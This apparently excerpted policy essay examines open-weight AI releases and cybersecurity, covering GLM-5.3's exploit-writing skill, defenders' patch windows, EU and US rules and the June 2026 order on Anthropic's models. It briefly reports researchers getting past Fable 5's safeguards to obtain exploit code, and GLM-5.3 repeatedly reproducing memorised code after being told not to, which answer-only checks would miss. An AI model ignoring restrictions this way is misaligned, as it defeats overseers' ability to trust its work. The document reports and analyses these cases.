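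*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the Kimi K3 test as a sign that open-weight models might be less dangerous than feared. That was a fair assessment of Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 was much better at exploitation. Within about two months of the joint test, Anthropic had counted 50 working browser exploits from GLM-5.3, which anyone could download.

### How long defenders had

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Defenders had a head start from then until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. It lasted 140 days if noze's date of 25 August is right, or 143 days if the release came on 28 August. Z.ai's decision to wait accounts for 11 of the 140 days, or 14 of the 143, which is 8% to 10% of the head start. The rest was the time Z.ai needed to catch up.

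These figures apply only to the first organisations in Project Glasswing. Others had less time with a model of this kind.

| Defenders | Early access began | Days until the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing | 7 April | 140 to 143 |
| About 150 organisations that joined later | 2 June | 84 to 87 |
| Z.ai's launch partners | 14 August, or earlier for some testers | 11 to 14, or more |
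| Defenders without early access | None | 0 |

Defenders in the last row could still use less capable models and, from June, Fable 5, whose filters blocked some security work. Attackers could already use GLM-5.2, which had been available to download since 16 June.

Whether 140 days is enough depends on how quickly developers write patches and users install them. Developers usually have 90 days to patch a reported flaw. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 6 July, which left users about seven weeks to install a patch before GLM-5.3's weights came out. For one reported on 22 May, it ended on 20 August, about a week before the weights came out. For one found on the first day of Z.ai's delay, it ended on 12 November, 11 weeks after they came out.

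Maintainers often needed more than two weeks to patch a flaw. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known patch in November, so two more weeks wouldn't have made much difference.

A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable program and its patch, and has to work out an attack. GLM-5.3's score on that test suggests it can help criminals attack people who are slow to update. Chmura predicted in April that criminals would increasingly exploit known flaws in systems whose owners hadn't installed the patches.

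A two-week delay is most useful for finishing repairs that are already under way. The maker of a browser that updates itself can finish a patch and deliver it to most users in that time. A hospital that has to test every update on its equipment probably can't install one that quickly, and a volunteer who has just received 30 reports may not have read them all. The delay would have helped more if Z.ai had tied publication to repairs, for example by waiting until developers had patched the most serious flaws its partners found. The totals Z.ai announced in August counted flaws found, and news reports didn't say how many of them developers had fixed.

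A longer delay by Z.ai alone might also have achieved less than it seems. Other Chinese companies were developing similar models and could have released one while Z.ai waited. Lawfare published the view that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. Even if that's true in the long run, delaying criminals' access to a model gives defenders time to secure more systems.

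### What defenders gain from open weights

GLM-5.3 was also a new tool for people who had been waiting for access to a model like Mythos Preview. Z.ai offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws and to give their maintainers access to the model. Companies that don't want to send an outsider the code they are checking can run it on their own computers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

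Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restricting the best hosted models puts defenders at a disadvantage. An attacker who uses a hosted model risks exposing their methods and targets, because the provider keeps logs. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because someone could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and they could also fine-tune it to accept any request. Saxe concludes that defenders and the companies that make security products should get the best closed models quickly, even if some attackers gain access too.

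This argument is strongest for attackers who can't already run a powerful model in private. It is less clear that giving everyone the same tool helps both sides equally, because a defender has to repair a flaw on every machine, while an attacker needs only one that someone forgot to fix. Saxe would reply that attackers have the tool anyway, a claim that became more plausible with each release.

Defenders also have to check whether the model obeys restrictions. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. A company that checked only the answers wouldn't have noticed. Irregular advises organisations to test this before they let the model work on their systems unsupervised.

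### Attacks attributed to open-weight models

In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. The attack came before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so that release can't have caused it. "Open-source AI agents" may also refer to the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a plan, which can work with a hosted model as well as a downloaded one. The case shows that attackers used freely available AI tools against a government, but it's weaker evidence about open weights.

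In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking tools cheaper and easier to get, although the AI-written exploits researchers had seen in real attacks were still poor. On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

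It counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But only about six weeks had passed since the release, and criminals need time to learn a new tool and build it into their operations. Intruders can also remain inside a network for months before anyone notices. As with LLaMA, investigators may not be able to tell that a downloaded model was used, so public reports will probably understate the share of attacks that use open weights.

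## Laws and proposals to control distribution

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get official approval before publishing a model's weights. Governments have instead set duties for developers, restricted foreign access to hosted models and negotiated voluntary testing. Most of these measures depend on the developer controlling the model, so they are much less effective once anyone can download it.

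### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the company is based. These models, which include large language models, can do many kinds of task. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the European Commission could now inspect such models, block them from the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

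Open-weight models can be exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. A licence like LLaMA's, which allowed only noncommercial research, wouldn't qualify. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

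The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For a model with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A model with 8 billion weights trained on the same text comes to about 7 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold.

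Developers of models with systemic risk must test them (including by simulating attacks), report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Tse and colleagues note that these duties apply even when the licence is open. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release. It therefore encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model.

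These priorities are sensible for the largest language models, but the limit probably leaves out most models that people run at home, including the image generators that 4chan users use to make sexual deepfakes.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission could order a developer to withdraw a model, and European companies would have to stop selling access to it, but private copies of published weights would keep working. Someone who modifies a model can become legally responsible for the new version if the change significantly affects its capabilities or systemic risk. It's unclear whether removing a model's refusals would count. Even if it did, the Commission would have to identify the uploader of the altered copy, who may be anonymous and live outside Europe.

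### US export controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule also limited how many advanced chips some countries could buy. It didn't apply to weights that a developer had already published.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

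If the rule had stayed in force, it could have stopped an American company from selling its model weights to a foreign customer, but it would not have stopped a company from publishing its weights or restricted models developed abroad.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Thirteen months later, the same administration used export law against a hosted model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and given selected partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

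On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day.

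The department relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how dangerous the bypass was. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot. If that's right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could already do with a model on their own computers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it, because several of the models were on public sale.

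The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. A developer couldn't have imposed such a filter on weights it had already published.

### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the department's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law.

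If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, export law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. This applies only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of software wasn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

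The department could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology, because a rival can train its own model on many of them. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on showing technology to foreigners exclude that version. The department had also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but its order covered foreigners from every country. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later.

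Export law may be weakest for the releases that are hardest to reverse. Giving a foreigner a private copy of a model's weights is probably an export, but letting the same person query the model over the internet may not be. Publishing the weights could take them outside the regulations, which exempt software that is already widely available.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. A developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides based on the model's hacking skills, using classified tests. The developer can then give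 the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and consult officials about who those partners should be. The executive order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

This is staged release with the government as the first outside tester. OpenAI did something similar in June, when it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards wider access.

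The scheme leaves out open-weight models, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A practical defence of the exemption is that open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by several months, so testing closed models gives officials early warning of what open ones will soon do. But those tests don't show whether a particular open-weight model has unusual abilities or safeguards that are easy to remove. Testing before release also matters more for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. On 4 August, officials told companies that they were considering including open-weight models in the scheme, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

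Outsiders can't judge the scheme's standards. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Only a few companies had attended the briefing, and smaller developers feared that the rules would entrench the largest companies. The White House finalised the scheme in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

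HSF Kramer also doubts that the scheme is truly voluntary, because a company that refuses to take part risks sudden export controls. Taking part may not protect a company either. Anthropic had let the government test its models before release, but the Commerce Department still restricted them three days after launch.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that all six are American. The accord therefore does not cover Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which develop many of the most capable open-weight models.

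### Chinese rules

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in China, whether their models are open or closed. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules mostly concern censorship, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with the dangers of advanced models. Providers have to follow them before and after the weights are published. Someone who downloads a Chinese model in Europe and runs it privately isn't offering a service in China, so the rules don't apply to them.

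For openly released models, the Chinese national standards committee TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users about the risks and their own security responsibilities. This could improve the information developers publish with a model, but a list of prohibited uses doesn't prevent someone who has the weights from using the model in those ways.

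### Proposals for stricter control

Researchers and politicians have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. Tse and colleagues want developers to base the form of release on risk, and hosting sites to take over some of the monitoring. Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of openness. Two bills in the US Congress would impose legal duties. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a bill from Senator Mark Warner, and *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains one in the House.

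| Proposal | Whom it would bind | When it would act | What it could do after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk zones for open-weight models | Developers and hosts that adopt it | Mainly before release | Hosts could monitor and limit altered copies |
| Tiers of openness | Developers, under shared standards | Before each widening of access | Nothing about existing copies |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Developers of frontier models | At least 21 days before release | The NSA would know what to prepare for |
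| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Throughout development, with yearly audits | Reporting could continue, but securing those weights would be pointless |
| Duties on hosting sites | Sites that distribute or run models | When someone uploads or uses a model | Slow the spread of copies |

Tse and colleagues base their risk zones on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what an attacker could make it do, and how well society can cope. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. Deciding when that happens takes judgement rather than calculation. If maintainers take months to repair software flaws, for example, a developer has a reason to wait longer before publishing a model that finds them.

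The four factors also affect one another. A skilled team can publish a copy without safeguards, so the developer has to judge the release by what its most skilled likely attacker could do, even if most users have no technical training.

Under the framework, an open-weight model would need more testing the closer it comes to the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them would need an outside audit and the most thorough tests, while one far behind would need only simple checks. This saves effort, but a model can be dangerous even if it trails the best closed ones. The framework's fixed "red lines" partly correct for this by suspending a release that crosses them, whatever competitors have done.

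Z.ai co-wrote the framework, which presents the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of matching access to risk. The framework reserves full publication for models that would remain acceptably safe if someone removed their safeguards. Z.ai gave partners access first, but it reported no test of a version without safeguards. The framework is voluntary and leaves much to the developer's judgement.

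Özcan and colleagues would require developers to provide credible evidence that they can manage a model's risks before widening access to it. They don't regard the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. They also warn against treating all open-weight models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Tiers would need common standards to work, since one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

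Warner's bill would make government testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs. With the weights, the agency could fine-tune the model to look for its worst-case abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But it couldn't block the release. According to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, the NSA would only offer guidance, and developers wouldn't have to fix the problems it found. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do, so it could cover a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss.

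A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day its model remained available, or $36.5 million a year. It's unclear how this would work for downloaded weights, which stay available whatever the developer does. Collecting the fine from a company in China would also be difficult.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish plans for protecting their weights, responding to incidents and deciding when to release a model, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Better security could prevent thefts and some leaks. It would do less to stop an approved recipient from deliberately passing on a copy, as someone did with LLaMA, unless the rules also covered everyone who receives the weights.

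### Duties on hosting sites

Once a developer publishes a model, the sites that distribute it become the most practical place for controls. Tse and colleagues suggest that hosts check some users' identities and monitor how people use models. They also describe tools that could help a host recognise altered copies, either by inferring which original a model came from or by finding a hidden mark in its weights. A determined person can defeat both methods, but these methods would make it harder to restore a deleted model just by renaming it.

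A law could require hosts to use such tools or to respond to complaints within a deadline. The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, but not for removing the models and adapters that make them. Hugging Face's policy goes further than that law, though the site applies it unevenly. A legal duty would give the site a stronger reason to act on models that clearly break its rules, such as those made to produce pornography of named celebrities.

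Hosting duties would have more effect on the largest models, which few people can run themselves, than on small models and deepfake adapters. If the duties covered only the best-known sites, people could move models elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban on models of real people.

Such duties could also harm legitimate users. A site facing large fines might delete every model with weaker refusals, including those that security teams need to investigate attacks. Identity checks would deter some researchers. Limiting compulsory removal to models with a clearly abusive purpose would avoid much of this harm, but it would leave most general uncensored models online.

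### The case for open weights

The order against Anthropic gave supporters of open weights one of their best arguments. Without warning, one government cut off companies around the world from a product they had paid for. It couldn't have done this if the model had been running on those companies' own computers. Hospitals, banks and governments that depend on AI therefore have good reason to want models that foreign officials can't switch off.

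Open weights also make power over AI less concentrated. If the best models are available only as hosted services, a few companies decide what people may use them for, what they pay and who gets the newest version first. In the United States, those companies and a few officials now choose some early users in private. Published weights let competitors, universities and smaller countries build on a model without anyone's permission. For example, they can adapt it to a language with too few speakers to interest a large company.

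Independent researchers need a model's weights for work that a hosted service doesn't allow. With the weights, they can study the model's internal calculations, repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and test a developer's claims without asking for access. They can also attack the model with the tools a criminal would use. Safety research benefits from this access as much as any other field, and so do defences against misuse.

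Privacy and cost matter for everyday use. Open-weight models let a doctor analyse records without sending them to another company, and people can use small ones where the internet is unreliable. For academics who now rely on unofficial resellers, an open-weight model is safer and lets them know which model they are using.

The economic benefits of open-weight AI could be large, but researchers have mostly inferred them from other kinds of openness. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% to national economies. They found little direct research on open-weight AI, but they found nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, 98% more than the year before.

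These arguments are strong, but they don't all require immediate publication. A developer can give approved researchers the weights under an agreement, and a hospital can run a model that is a year old. Such access preserves some of the benefits at lower risk, as long as someone fair decides who gets it, but it doesn't give users the same independence, because the developer can refuse them.

Open weights don't remove every kind of dependence. The largest models need hardware that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so publishing their weights gives more power to companies and governments than to individuals. A country that runs a Chinese model on its own computers can keep that version indefinitely, but it still relies on a Chinese company for the next version.

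### Who argues for openness and who for caution

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is one of the most prominent supporters of open release. In July 2026 Nvidia published an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which compares open-weight models with the open-source software that companies, scientists and the US military rely on. It argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than a single leading model. Microsoft also published the letter.

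Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that these positions tend to match how the companies make money. Nvidia sells chips to people who train and run models, so it benefits when more models are in use. Microsoft rents out computing power that can run them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control, and free alternatives threaten that business. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public when the letter appeared.

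Elizabeth Seger and colleagues weighed the risks and benefits of open release in a 2023 study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that does not sell chips or models. They also looked at other ways to achieve the goals of open release. Tse and colleagues cite the study in support of staged release and controlled access.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation that would block unsafe releases of powerful models. Anthropic wants such rules to apply equally to all frontier developers. A rule requiring companies to monitor users, however, would be routine for Anthropic and impossible for a developer that publishes its weights. Anthropic has also accepted disadvantages itself, by delaying its Mythos models and blocking some harmless requests to Fable 5.

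A company's interests are a reason to check its evidence, but they don't make its argument wrong. Nvidia could be right that open weights help researchers even if it profits from them, and Anthropic could be right that GLM-5.3 helps attackers even if it profits from restrictions.

### Did the June order move users to a Chinese model?

A national limit may achieve little if users can switch to another country's models. In a 4 August letter, US senators argued that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was increasing the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026).

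The events of June seem to support them. The Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June, and people could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from 16 June. A foreign company that had lost Fable 5 could then replace it with a model that the US government couldn't withdraw.

The order can't have caused Z.ai to develop GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes longer than four days. At most, it could have affected the release date. Showing that it did would require evidence that Z.ai had planned to publish the model later and moved the date forward because of the order.

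The release of a model soon after the order could easily be a coincidence. Chinese companies released at least four prominent open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 and GLM-5.3) between mid-June and late August, or roughly one every three weeks. If releases happened at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any four-day period would be 1 − e^(−4/21), or about 17%. This is only a rough estimate, because releases aren't actually random and a different choice of models would change the rate.

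Even if Z.ai had published the model early, this wouldn't show that Anthropic's customers switched to it. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which gave few companies time to come to depend on it. Customers could also use Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't cover, or OpenAI's hosted models. Legion said that losing access had significantly affected its business, but its lawsuit isn't evidence that it moved to a Chinese model.

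Data on which models the same customers used before, during and after the order would be better evidence. If foreign customers increased their use of GLM-5.2 much more than American customers did, the order might be the cause. But Anthropic shut out Americans as well, so this comparison would mainly show how customers reacted to the legal risk, not to the shutdown itself. Researchers could also check whether customers returned to Fable 5 in July, and whether GLM-5.2 spread faster than Z.ai's previous models.

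Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because the safeguards on leading hosted models got in the way. This is a clearer example of restrictions moving a user to a Chinese model, although the restrictions weren't export controls. The objection therefore has some basis in practice, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

How much switching matters depends on a government's goal. If it wants to keep foreign companies loyal to American suppliers, every customer who leaves is a loss. But a restriction can still delay attackers when the best alternative is weaker. In June, GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so anyone who had to use it was at a disadvantage. GLM-5.3 reduced that disadvantage in August.

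Governments could limit switching by agreeing on common rules for the most dangerous models, but they are far from agreement. In a declaration at a Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public good. Özcan and colleagues note that the declaration didn't address the specific risks of advanced models, and that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it.
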